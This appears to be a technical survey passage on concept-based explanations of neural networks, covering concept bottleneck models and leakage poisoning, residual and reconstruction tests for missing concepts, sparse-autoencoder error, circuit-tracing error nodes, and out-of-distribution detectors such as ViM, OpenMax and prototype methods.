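The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits. If it had picked them at random, the other 15% would still have leaked at the 30% rate of the version without rejection, and overall leakage would have been 0.15 × 30% = 4.5%. Most of the drop from 30% to 2% is therefore not evidence that the model rejected the right images. The concept scores themselves did not become cleaner either, since the version without rejection leaked about as much as an ordinary CBM.

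The rejection rate is more informative. With thresholds that accept at least 90% of the training images, the GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits. This is useful evidence that it can detect unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show that its concepts are purer.

The leakage in the ordinary CBM shows that its scores contain information about unlisted things, but not that a deployed CBM would use this information well. In the experiment, the classifier that sorted odd from even was trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar digits. In normal use, the final classifier would be trained before any unfamiliar digit arrived. It wouldn't have learned what a score of 0.10 on "four" means for a 9, and might just as easily respond to it arbitrarily.

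The GlanceNet rejected almost all of the moving shapes, mostly because it reconstructed them badly. Yet each picture still contained a shape with a size and a rotation, so every listed concept still applied. The model detected that the pictures were unusual, but did not test whether its concepts could still describe them. As a result, someone who only wanted to know whether a rejected picture showed a square or a heart would have received no answer.

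### When an expert's corrections stop helping

Rejecting an input also prevents experts from correcting its concepts, even when a radiologist, for instance, could still read an X-ray that is too noisy for the model. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) left GlanceNets out of their comparison in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* for this reason, and studied how much corrections help on OOD inputs.

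Many recent CBMs are deliberately designed to leak, because a strict bottleneck loses accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary CBM was 71% accurate with 112 concepts but only 56% with 22 of them. Designers therefore add a bypass, which carries other information from the image to the final classifier. One kind adds a separate prediction to the one made from the concepts. Another, the concept embedding model (CEM), represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, which leaves room for extra details. With the same 22 concepts, a CEM reached 74%.

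The bypass causes problems when the image is unfamiliar. In an ordinary CBM, a correction replaces a concept's score with a fixed value, such as 1 for "present". Once an expert has corrected every concept, nothing from the image reaches the final classifier. In a model with a bypass, information from the unfamiliar image still reaches the classifier after the corrections and can spoil the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

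The clearest comparison is between two versions of a post-hoc CBM, which adds concept vectors to a network that has already learned the task. The table shows percentage accuracy on CUB for clean photographs and for photographs with random black and white specks in up to 10% of their colour values.

| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all concepts corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all concepts corrected |
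|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 71.0 | 98.0 | 14.4 | 98.0 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0 | 83.5 | 3.8 | 83.8 |
| Post-hoc CBM with bypass | 71.8 | 88.1 | 4.3 | 50.3 |

The bypass improved accuracy on clean photographs, with or without corrections. On noisy photographs, it lowered accuracy by over 33 percentage points once the expert had corrected all the concepts. An explanation from the model with the bypass would then list 112 correct concepts next to a species name that was wrong about half the time.

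The 98% for the ordinary CBM overstates how well it would do in practice. The researchers gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels, so correcting every concept comes close to revealing the species. In practice, an expert would correct only a few concepts, and the advantage of having no bypass would be smaller. The comparison between the two post-hoc models is fairer, since both received the same corrections.

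### A bypass that closes when the model is unsure

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wanted to keep the bypass for familiar inputs and close it for unfamiliar ones. They had noticed that concept predictions were less certain for noisy photographs, so they used this uncertainty to control the bypass. In their model, MixCEM, each concept has two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". Both have the form

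e = g + (1 − H(p)) × u

where g is a fixed vector that is the same for every input, u is the bypass information computed from this particular input, and p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. The entropy of the prediction is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If p is 0.5, the entropy is 1 and the bypass passes none of u. It passes 53% of u if p is 0.9 and 92% if p is 0.99. The model then mixes the "present" and "absent" vectors in the proportions p and 1 − p and sends the result to the final classifier.

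Training includes an extra term that rewards correct predictions from the fixed vectors alone, with the true concept values, so that the model learns to predict without the bypass. Training also switches off bypasses at random. Finally, the researchers adjust the concept probabilities on held-out familiar data so that, for example, predictions of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

On familiar inputs, MixCEM was as accurate as a CEM with the 22 concepts on CUB, and at worst, across six tasks, it was about two points behind the best concept model. On noisy images, corrections helped it much more than they helped other models with a bypass. The researchers report improvements of up to about 48% over a CEM on an animal dataset with only 9 of its 85 concepts. The advantage also appeared with blurred, shrunken and rotated images. When photographs of house numbers replaced handwritten digits,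 MixCEM's AUROC after all corrections was about 31 points higher than a CEM's, but only about 3 points higher than that of a probabilistic CBM that also represents concepts by fixed vectors.

Without an expert, MixCEM improved modestly on a CEM. In the CUB test with 22 concepts, both models were about 74% accurate on clean photographs. When noise affected 5% of the pixels, MixCEM's accuracy fell to 30% and the CEM's to 24%.

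### Confident mistakes and confident absences

The formula closes the bypass when the model is uncertain, but the model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input, in which case entropy is low and the bypass stays open. If a detector has learned to treat blue backgrounds as evidence for "wings", as in Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's example, an empty sky might score 0.99, and 92% of the bypass information would pass.

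MixCEM's concept detectors are linear, so they can also become very confident far from the data. In the earlier example, multiplying an activation by ten raised its score from 0.73 to 0.99995. In MixCEM, that change would raise the share of bypass information that passes from 16% to 99.9%.

The formula also has a problem with inputs that match no listed concept. Suppose an unfamiliar object contains none of them and the model correctly gives each a probability of 0.01. Entropy is as low at 0.01 as at 0.99, so 92% of every bypass stays open. As the model correctly lowers these probabilities further, it relies more on information that the explanation doesn't show.

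Adjusting the probabilities doesn't solve either problem. The adjustment multiplies each concept's raw score by one number and adds another before the sigmoid, with both numbers fitted on familiar data. If an unfamiliar input has a more extreme raw score than any familiar one, it will still have a more extreme probability afterwards, assuming the multiplier is positive.

An expert's correction might not close the bypass either. As the method is written, the correction changes the proportions in which the "present" and "absent" vectors mix. But those vectors already contain the bypass information, scaled by the model's uncertainty. If the model was confidently wrong about "wings", the unfamiliar information will still pass through after the expert corrects the concept.

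This is consistent with the measured results because the tests did not include such inputs. Noise, blur, new backgrounds and house numbers are covariate shifts, so every image still belongs to a known class and an expert can still identify its concepts. Noise also tends to make predictions uncertain, and the formula detects this uncertainty. For an object from a new class, no set of corrections could lead to the right label, so accuracy after corrections would be meaningless.

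The experiments also don't show how much of the improvement comes from the formula. The researchers varied the extra training term, the random switching and the adjustment of probabilities, but did not test MixCEM with only the entropy factor removed. Reducing the weight of the extra training term made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images, so teaching the model to work from fixed vectors may matter at least as much as closing the bypass. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also note that if an image is so unusual that even the expert can't recognise a concept, nobody can correct that concept, and the model may fail to block the harmful information.

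### Adapting the bottleneck to new data

Another approach is to adapt the CBM to new data after deployment. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, do this with batches of unlabelled inputs. Their CBM is built on a large pretrained network. For each new image, two simpler classifiers on the same network each predict a class, and the more confident prediction serves as a provisional label.

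The method, CONDA, first moves the concept vectors so that the concept scores for each provisional class resemble those from the original training data. It then retrains the final classifier on the provisional labels. Last, it adds a few concept vectors to cover concepts the original list may have missed.

The largest gain came on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the usual pairing of landbirds with land and waterbirds with water changes after training. CONDA raised the accuracy of one CBM from 32.0% to 60.7%. With two classes, guessing would give 50%. One of the classifiers that supplied the provisional labels reached 61.1% without any concepts, which suggests that the adapted CBM had nearly matched the classifier it learned from. With correct labels in place of the provisional ones, CONDA reached 95.4%.

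Adaptation can reduce accuracy when the provisional labels are poor. On very noisy photographs of cats and dogs, one CBM's accuracy fell from 89.0% before adaptation to 67.6% after the first two steps.

CONDA also assumes that the set of classes stays the same. It would provisionally label a photograph of a bat "landbird" or "waterbird", and its first step would then move the concept vectors to make the bat's scores look more typical of that class. The scores would be less likely to warn a reader that something was unusual, although the concepts would describe the bat no better than before. Because each batch starts from the vectors that the previous one left, enough bats could also distort the explanations for later photographs of birds. To prevent this, someone would have to use a separate method to detect unfamiliar classes and remove them before adapting the model.

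## Detecting a missing concept from the unexplained part of an activation

When an inventory lacks a concept that the network represents, part of the activation h usually ends up in the residual, r = h − Dc, where the columns of D are concept vectors and c holds their amounts. If a method already reconstructs the activation, subtracting that reconstruction from h gives the residual. CAVs and CBMs don't reconstruct the activation, but their concept vectors can serve as the columns of D, with c fitted by least squares.

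The residual test measures how much of the activation the inventory misses:

u = ‖r‖² / ‖h‖²

In the toy layer, u is 0.93 for input A and 0 for input B. A user can set a threshold by measuring u on familiar inputs that weren't used to build the inventory, then choosing a value that, say, 95% of them fall below. The inputs have to be new because an inventory fits the data it was built from unusually well. GlanceNets sets its limit on redrawing error in much the same way, but uses the training images. If all activations share a large constant component, it helps to subtract that component first, because it otherwise inflates ‖h‖² and makes u small for every input.

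A residual threshold set for one network is of little use for another. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for SAEs with 8,192 features on COCO, a dataset of ordinary captioned photographs. For one version of the vision model DINOv2, the residual was 0.39 with 32 active features and 0.30 with 128. For BGE, a small text model, the corresponding residuals were 0.19 and 0.13, so a residual of 0.3, which is normal for the vision model, would be unusually high.

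Many image networks have a separate activation for each position in a picture, often arranged in a grid such as 7 × 7. An unlisted object on the roof of a police van may fill only two or three positions, so averaging over the whole grid can hide its residual. Using the largest u in the picture avoids this, but the threshold must then be based on the largest u in each familiar picture. If each of the 49 positions had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, 92% of familiar pictures would cause a false alarm.

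There is some evidence that the test detects unfamiliar inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) finds that inputs unlike a language model's usual data often have a larger SAE reconstruction error, and that the SAE needs more features to describe them.

### Replacing the activation with its reconstruction

A second test measures how much the residual matters to the output. It runs the rest of the network once on h and once on Dc, and compares the results. For a single class score f, the share of the output that changes is

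|f(h) − f(Dc)| / |f(h)|

For input A with class weights (2, 1, 0.5), this ratio is the 44% that the concept attributions missed. The ratio becomes unstable when the class score is close to zero, so it is often safer to compare the two sets of class probabilities. Neither comparison requires the correct label, so both work on a single unlabelled input.

The two tests can disagree, and each combination suggests something different.

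| | Output hardly changes | Output changes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Small residual** | The concepts cover the decision, or something new resembles known concepts | The network is very sensitive to a small part that the concepts miss |
| **Large residual** | Something unlisted is present but hardly affects this output | Something unlisted probably affected the output |

The output is the main evidence of whether the explanation accounts for the label, but the residual is more useful for checking whether the concept inventory still suits the data.

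A large residual has no effect on the output if it lies entirely in the null space, which contains the directions that no class score depends on. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that changed images drastically while confining the change in the activation to these directions. The results looked like none of the training images, but the classifier stayed confident. The output can also stay the same because the effects of two unlisted concepts cancel out, so a small change in the output doesn't prove that the residual was irrelevant.

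Comparisons between dictionaries also show that explaining more variance doesn't always preserve more of the model's predictive performance. *ReSAE* (2026) trains each SAE only on the part of a layer's activation that an earlier layer doesn't linearly predict. With reconstructions inserted at several layers at once, these SAEs preserved more predictive performance than ordinary SAEs did, even though they explained less of the variance.

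The output can also change because the reconstruction is an unnatural input for the later layers. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports conflicting findings on this. One analysis found that SAE reconstructions harmed a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later analyses found no such difference when the random changes were replaced with changes along the direction between two real activations. A sensible control is therefore to move h the same distance in such a direction and see whether the output changes as much.

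### Giving the residual a place in the explanation

Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) puts the residual into the explanation itself. In this method, by Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, a concept can cover several directions at once. The method groups activations that can be written as mixtures of a few others in the same group, and the main directions of variation in each group form one concept. Everything at right angles to all the concepts goes into one extra subspace, the orthogonal complement. An activation then splits in exactly one way:

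h = h₁ + … + hₙ + h⊥

Here h₁ to hₙ are the parts that belong to the n concepts, and h⊥ is the part in the complement. At the last layer, the relevance of each part is its dot product with the class weights w, so h⊥·w is the contribution that no concept explains. The contributions sum to the class score, apart from a constant.

The reader sees two maps of the picture for each concept and for the complement. One shows where that part of the activation is strong, and the other shows where it raises or lowers the class score. In the researchers' police-van example, the concepts seem to be windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The complement mainly covers the background and is the only part that lowers the score.

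If something unlisted stood on the van, the complement should be strong at that spot. But Vielhaben and colleagues rescale the activations in each picture so that the longest has length one. The map therefore shows where the complement is strong compared with the rest of the picture. To tell whether it is stronger than in other police vans, a reader would also need the value before rescaling and its usual range.

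MCD also reports a completeness score for each class:

completeness = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² / ‖w‖²

where w⊥ is the part of the class weights that lies in the complement. The formula doesn't contain h, so the score is the same for every picture. In the toy layer with weights (2, 1, 0.5), completeness is 1 − 0.25/5.25, or 95%. For input A, however, the complement supplies 44% of the class score, because its third unit is unusually active.

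The later version by Grobrügge and colleagues gives an example output with a bar for each concept's importance and a completeness score of 0.66. The score would still be 0.66 if someone used that class's concepts to explain an unfamiliar object. The researchers tested their explanations by removing or restoring concepts one at a time, but they left out image segments that best matched the complement because they assumed these carry little conceptual meaning. That assumption may fail when a segment shows something new. Their study with 41 participants also asked only about listed concepts. Participants matched a highlighted region to the right concept out of five 70% of the time with the new method and 31% of the time with MCD. The researchers attribute MCD's low figure to similar concepts, which people could recognise individually but found hard to tell apart.

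An older completeness score measures predictions instead of weights. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, train a small network to turn concept scores back into an activation, then let the rest of the original network predict the label from it. The score is

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

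Leaving out a single concept can reduce this to zero. In their example, the answer depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even, so if one concept is left out, the others don't help predict the answer and accuracy falls to chance.

The completeness score is an average over a validation set, so it can hide rare failures. If a network is 90% accurate, chance is 10%, and the concepts fail on 1% of all inputs, all of which the network gets right, completeness is still 79/80, or almost 99%. The small network can also learn to infer a missing concept from the scores of others, as the leaky CBM in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment did, and that inference may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

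Other methods discard the residual. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, rebuild an image's activation from a few concepts and train a new classifier on the reconstruction alone. On 11 familiar tasks, this classifier averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for one trained on the original activations. The explanation covers everything the new classifier uses, so the output test would show no change for any input. But when an input contains something new, the classifier never receives the part of the activation that the concepts miss, and the reader still sees a complete explanation. The developer could still compute the residual before discarding it and use it as a warning.

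### Error nodes in language models

Circuit graphs show the residual as separate nodes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) graph the steps a language model takes to produce its next token for one prompt. They use a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts the output of a network block instead of reconstructing its input. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors. Each error node holds the difference between a block's real output and the transcoder's prediction. Including these differences makes the graph's final output match the model's exactly on that prompt.

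Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so an explanation that reaches one can't be traced any further back. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. The graph did show where the explanation stopped, which a list of the nearest concepts would not.

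Two scores summarise how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

The replacement score is lower because errors enter at every step. If 80% of the input to each node comes from features or tokens, only 64% of a two-step explanation is free of errors. With a simpler transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37, as expected if the paths were longer.

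Both scores are calculated for a single prompt, so they can reveal a failure that a class-wide completeness score would miss. Ameisen and colleagues use them partly to find prompts that their method handles badly. However, displayed graphs omit minor nodes for readability, which can lower the scores. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with 55 nodes, the default setting. A low score for a displayed graph may therefore result from this simplification.

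A graph can also miss part of the computation without showing any error. The method doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier tokens. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to features marking the correct option, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the same split to SAEs, with one error term per layer. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* describes an open-source tool that computes each error node's direct effect on the features and outputs.

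These effects hold for the original prompt, but the error nodes may change if someone alters a feature. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested this by changing features inside a model and giving the later layers the exact new feature values. The predicted effect was still off by 0.269 on average with the residual from the original run, but almost exact with the residual from the altered run. So part of the features' effect on the output passes through the residual, and a graph with fixed error nodes misses it.

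### A score for an extra "unknown" class

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) turns a residual into evidence for a class called "unknown". It doesn't need a concept inventory, because it compares an activation with the directions that are common in the network's training data. Wang and colleagues take activations from 200,000 training images, shift them so that the class scores have no constant term, and find the directions that account for most of their squared length. They keep the top 1,000 directions in a large layer, or 512 in a smaller one. ViM's residual, s, is the part of a new activation outside these directions.

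The length of s becomes an extra logit:

unknown logit = α × ‖s‖

The constant α is the average highest logit on the training images divided by the average length of s. This puts the extra logit on the same scale as the real ones. The softmax then turns all the logits into probabilities, and the probability of "unknown" is the ViM score.

Suppose the highest logit averages 10 and the residual length ‖s‖ averages 5, so α is 2. A typical familiar picture then has an unknown logit of 10 and, if the other classes have much lower logits, a score of about 0.5. An unfamiliar picture with a highest logit of 8 and a residual length of 6 has an unknown logit of 12, which gives a score of 0.98. Because familiar pictures typically score about 0.5, the score isn't the literal probability that the input is new, and its threshold has to be set using familiar data.

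ViM combines the lower logits that Dietterich and Guyer observed for new objects with the size of the residual, which the logits don't capture. Pictures of textures, on which logit-based detectors do badly, had an average residual of 8.16. Pictures of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection averaged only 4.65, and ViM was less successful on them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the residuals of these pictures contain too little information.

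Comparing the inventory residual r with the ViM residual s helps interpret a large r. If s is normal, the inventory probably lacks something that was common in the network's training data. If s is also large, the input has probably activated directions that the training data rarely activated. ViM doesn't show what the new content is, and its performance is limited by the network's activations.

### What ordinary SAE error contains

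A large residual doesn't always point to a missing concept, because SAEs make other kinds of error too. Engels and colleagues studied the errors of several hundred SAEs on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They propose that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense part, which is spread over too many directions for a short list of features to capture. The error then has three parts:

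r = features not yet learned + dense part + error introduced by the SAE

The last part arises when the SAE estimates the features it does have, for instance by giving one the wrong value or direction.

To estimate these parts, the researchers trained a linear map to predict the residual from the activation. If a missing feature has its own direction, its contribution to the residual is a projection of the activation, which a linear map can learn. The error introduced by the SAE depends on which features cross their thresholds, so a linear map should be unable to predict most of it.

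The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the residual, depending on the SAE, and often about half. For one SAE on Gemma 2 9B with about 16,000 features, the predictable and unpredictable parts were roughly equal. Under the proposed model, the predictable part is mostly dense structure and features the SAE hasn't learned, and the rest is mostly error the SAE introduces.

Engels and colleagues tested this on artificial activations to which they had added known amounts of each kind of error. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for dense noise and 0.90 for introduced error. But they built these activations from an SAE's own features, and a similar test with random directions failed. Separating the two kinds of error therefore depends on real features being arranged somewhat like those the SAE has learned.

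A further test gave weaker support. New SAEs left 54% of the variation in the predictable part unexplained and 59% in the unpredictable part, and the interpretability scores of their features differed by about five percentage points. These differences would probably be larger if one part contained many missing features and the other mostly contained the SAE's own mistakes.

Wider SAEs don't remove all the error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable share of the activation was roughly constant across SAE widths when the number of active features stayed the same. A better method of computing the feature values reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part.

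Making a sparse autoencoder (SAE) larger also doesn't necessarily add rare concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the training loss splits into one term per real feature, weighted by how often that feature occurs. Using another SAE feature for a common but complicated concept can therefore reduce the loss more than using it for a rare concept the SAE doesn't yet represent.

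These findings make individual residuals hard to interpret. Both parts of the error harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the output test can't separate a missing concept from error the SAE introduced. A larger SAE isn't an independent check either, since large and small SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

Some inputs are always hard to reconstruct, so a better threshold might vary with the input. In most cases, a linear function of the activation predicted 70–95% of the variation in the residual's squared length. A detector could therefore compare each residual with the size expected for that activation. But the prediction works partly by identifying which familiar activations contain features missing from the inventory. Subtracting the expected size would hide those gaps, so the corrected test would work better for new content than for concepts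 the inventory has always lacked.

### Missing concepts that leave little residual

A new thing that resembles a mixture of known concepts, like the spacesuit with the same activation as input B, leaves no residual at all. Even partial overlap can hide it. Suppose the inventory normally misses 32% of an activation's squared length, roughly what Fel and colleagues' figure for NMF on ResNet50 implies. A new object supplies 10% of the squared length, at right angles to the familiar content, and the known concepts absorb three-quarters of that contribution. Then

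u = 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.313

The new object makes u slightly smaller. In this simple case, u rises only if the inventory covers the new content less well than it covers ordinary content.

A large dictionary can weaken the test further. In a plane, non-negative combinations of three arrows at 120° to each other can reach every point. In a layer with 768 units, 769 well-placed directions can do the same, and SAEs usually have many times more features than the layer has units. Without a limit on the number of active features, such a dictionary could reconstruct every activation exactly, for any input. Allowing more active features lowers the residual on familiar inputs, but it also allows more combinations of existing features that could approximate a new concept.

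*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when activations all lie along one line, infinitely many Top-K SAEs can reconstruct them perfectly, even with only two active features. Some pairs of these SAEs have almost no active features in common. Such activations are an extreme version of those in layers where a single component dominates.

The proof uses two features that point to opposite sides of the line, so their sideways parts cancel. If each is at an angle of 80° to the line, its cosine similarity to the activation is only 0.17, but the two still reproduce the activation exactly when each feature's value is 2.88 times the activation's length. A penalty on the size of the feature values would discourage this solution, because a single feature along the line needs a value of only 1 times that length. A basic Top-K SAE has no such penalty, so training on reconstruction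 error alone does not favor the single matching feature.

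## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from unusual concept patterns

An input can be unusual even if the concept inventory rebuilds its activation exactly, leaving no residual. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "police van", and the explanation lists "tyre" and "leaves" but not "police livery". Neither score is unusual by itself, since many pictures contain tyres or leaves, but the combination is unusual for a police van. Detecting this requires a record of the concept patterns that each class normally produces.

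### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, built such a record from a network's class scores. A picture of a hammerhead shark raises the scores for "hammerhead", other sharks, whales and large fish, but barely affects those for birds or baseballs. The 1,000 ImageNet classes therefore work somewhat like a concept inventory, and each class has a typical profile of scores across all of them. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax and can label an input "unknown".

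The preparation has two steps for each class:

1. Average the class scores over the training pictures that the network labels correctly. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure how far each of those pictures lies from the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances.

Using only the largest distances makes sense because the aim is to find where the class ends, not how its ordinary members are spread. The fitted curve turns a distance d into the probability that an input lies too far out to belong to the class:

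F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

The fit sets the constants τ, λ and κ. F is close to 0 at ordinary distances and approaches 1 beyond the farthest training pictures. A new picture then goes through four more steps:

3. Take the ten classes with the highest scores and compute the picture's distance from the mean of each.
4. Remove part of each of these scores. For the class in place i, the share removed is (10 − i)/10 × F(d).
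5. Add up everything removed. The total becomes the score for "unknown", and a softmax turns all 1,001 scores into probabilities.
6. Reject the picture if "unknown" wins, or if the winning class has too low a probability.

The paper's printed algorithm has the exponential in place of F, which would penalise typical pictures, so the version here follows the paper's prose description.

Suppose a strange fish scores 10 for "hammerhead" and 6 for "great white", and its scores for the other classes are negligible. A softmax would give "hammerhead" 98%. If F is 0.8 for the first class and 0.5 for the second, OpenMax removes 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the first score and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the second. That leaves 2.8 and 3.6, and "unknown" gets a score of 7.2 + 2.4 = 9.6. After a softmax, "unknown" has over 99% of the probability.

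Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, with 50,000 images from known categories, 15,000 from unknown categories and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which the network labels with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a softmax with the best rejection threshold. It was especially good at rejecting fooling images, because they raise the score of a single class without raising the scores of related classes.

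On the same class scores, the two-plane classifier of Scheirer and colleagues reached an F-measure of 0.407, compared with 0.595 for OpenMax. The F-measure balances missed detections against false ones. Fitting the curve to more than 20 distances made OpenMax reject more unknown pictures, but also more familiar ones.

A detector can reject a picture that contains only familiar objects. OpenMax, for example, often rejected ordinary ImageNet pictures with several objects. It rejected a picture of a jeep and an agama, a kind of lizard, but accepted separate crops of each. An unusual concept pattern can likewise come from two familiar things in one picture, so scoring separate regions is a sensible next step after a rejection.

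### Comparing an input with its class average

Karmacharya and colleagues use the same idea with SAE features in place of class scores. Their method, SAID, trains an SAE on each of several layers and stores the average feature values for every class. For a new input, let z be its feature values at one layer and μ the stored average for the class that the network predicts. The score for that layer is the cosine similarity

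s = z · μ / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

and the final score is the plain average of s over the layers. A low score suggests an unfamiliar input.

Suppose police vans average 3 on "tyre", 4 on "police livery" and 0 on "leaves". An ordinary van with values (2, 4, 1) scores 22 / (4.58 × 5) = 0.96. The odd picture from the start of this section, with values (3, 0, 4), scores 9 / (5 × 5) = 0.36. If a second layer gives the odd picture 0.80, its final score is 0.58.

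A second layer helps because different layers detect different kinds of novelty. Karmacharya and colleagues found that adding SAEs from intermediate layers to the one at the final layer raised AUROC on every dataset they tried. New classes in NINCO stood out most at the final layer, while textures and corrupted photographs stood out at earlier layers. Giving some layers more weight helped with particular kinds of shift, but choosing the weights requires knowing which kind to expect, so the researchers kept the plain average. Increasing the number of features beyond about 1,000 made little difference, and allowing more active features per input helped up to about 450.

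Cosine similarity was the best of the measures they compared. They suggest that in a sparse code, the relative pattern of concepts is more informative than their total activity. But cosine similarity does not measure that total. A picture with only a trace of tyre and livery, in the usual proportions, would score 1.0, even though weak activity is the main warning sign under the familiarity hypothesis. Bendale and Boult note a related problem with very large values. An input can lie far from a class in the same direction and still count as close by cosine distance alone, so they combined it with Euclidean distance.

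A more basic problem is that an average can describe a pattern that no member of the class has. Suppose half of all police vans score (1, 0) on two concepts, such as "side windows" and "prisoner compartment", and the other half score (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5). A picture with both concepts, (1, 1), has a cosine similarity of 1.0 to this average even though no police van has both, while the actual police vans have a similarity of only 0.71.

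In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) looked more closely at how the patterns of unfamiliar pictures differ. They trained a Top-K SAE on a vision transformer and defined a class's core features as those with the highest average values for that class. The core features of different classes hardly overlapped. Nature photographs that the network mistook for plant pots activated the core features of "plant pot" and almost none of those of "rosehip".

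An explanation of such a photograph would therefore list the concepts that usually accompany the label, which makes the mistake look well founded. The difference lies in the amounts. Real members of a class concentrate their activity in a few of the core features, while unfamiliar pictures activate these features more weakly and evenly. Oh and colleagues measure the second of these differences. They rescale the core values of the input, and those of the class average, so that each set adds up to 1, and compute

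score = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

where P is the input's profile and Q is the class's. If Q is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), an input with the same proportions scores 0, and one with the flatter profile (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) scores 0.17. The rescaling hides uniformly weak activity, as cosine similarity does. The score also leaves out every feature outside the core, so it could react to the missing livery on the police van but not to the leaves.

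### Several prototypes per class

In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues address the problem with averages by allowing a class to have several typical patterns. They also compare concept attributions instead of concept scores, so their detector tests for unusual reasons for a label. The concepts in their experiments are individual units of the network.

For each class, the method computes the attributions for many training pictures and fits a Gaussian mixture to them, which describes the data as a few overlapping clouds. The centre of each cloud is a prototype. Flamingos, for example, can have one prototype for birds standing in water and others for different viewpoints or distances. A new picture's score is the logarithm of its probability density under the mixture for its predicted class. In the police-van example with two patterns, the clouds would be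 centred at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The combination (1, 1) would lie away from both, so it would get a low score if the clouds were tight.

Subtracting the nearest prototype's concept attributions from a picture's also shows why the picture is unusual. In one flamingo picture, "water" contributed two percentage points more than in the prototype, and "red colour" three points less. These differences are more useful than a list of feathers, water and red because they also show which concepts contributed less than usual.

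In a test with groups of similar animals, such as eight kinds of cat, attributions were much better than activations for recognising that a picture of one species didn't fit the patterns of another. Across three networks, attributions reached an AUROC of 0.71, 0.79 and 0.83, while activations reached 0.61 at best. However, all the species were in the training data, so the networks had already learned which features distinguish them. For a new kind of input, the useful evidence may lie in features that hardly affect any class score, as Rabinowitz and colleagues argue, and attributions remove most of that evidence.

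For classifiers trained to recognise birds, the method separated birds from rooms, landscapes, textures and other objects with an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the highest softmax probability. These cases were easy because none of the unfamiliar pictures showed a bird. For classifiers trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a simple score that combines all the logits did slightly better than the method on average.

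A pattern can be typical of a class and still be misleading. A blurry picture of a scene passed as a "Windsor tie" because the network had learned to treat blur as evidence for that class, whose training pictures often had low resolution. For "carton", the most characteristic concept was a Chinese watermark. Pictures of cats in cartons first counted as outliers, but they got their own prototype when the researchers allowed more prototypes. What counts as normal therefore depends on the training data and the number of prototypes, so the prototypes are worth inspecting before they are trusted. The method also becomes unstable for classes with few examples.

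### Pushing an activation towards its class

Chhetri and colleagues test the fit between an input and its label by changing the activation. They add together the directions of the 20 SAE features that are most active for the predicted class and scale the sum to length one, which gives a class vector v. The detection score is the change in the predicted class's logit when they move the activation a short way along it:

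change = logit(h + βv) − logit(h)

Here β sets the step size. The researchers expect a small change for a genuine member of the class, because its activation already points in that direction, and a larger change for an unfamiliar input.

With a purely linear last layer, the change would be the same for every input, just as the TCAV derivative is. The test works because a vision transformer normalises the activation before the last set of weights, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. The change is then small when the activation already points along v. The division also makes the change larger when the original activation has a small spread. The score therefore reflects both a poor match with the class's concepts and weak activity overall.

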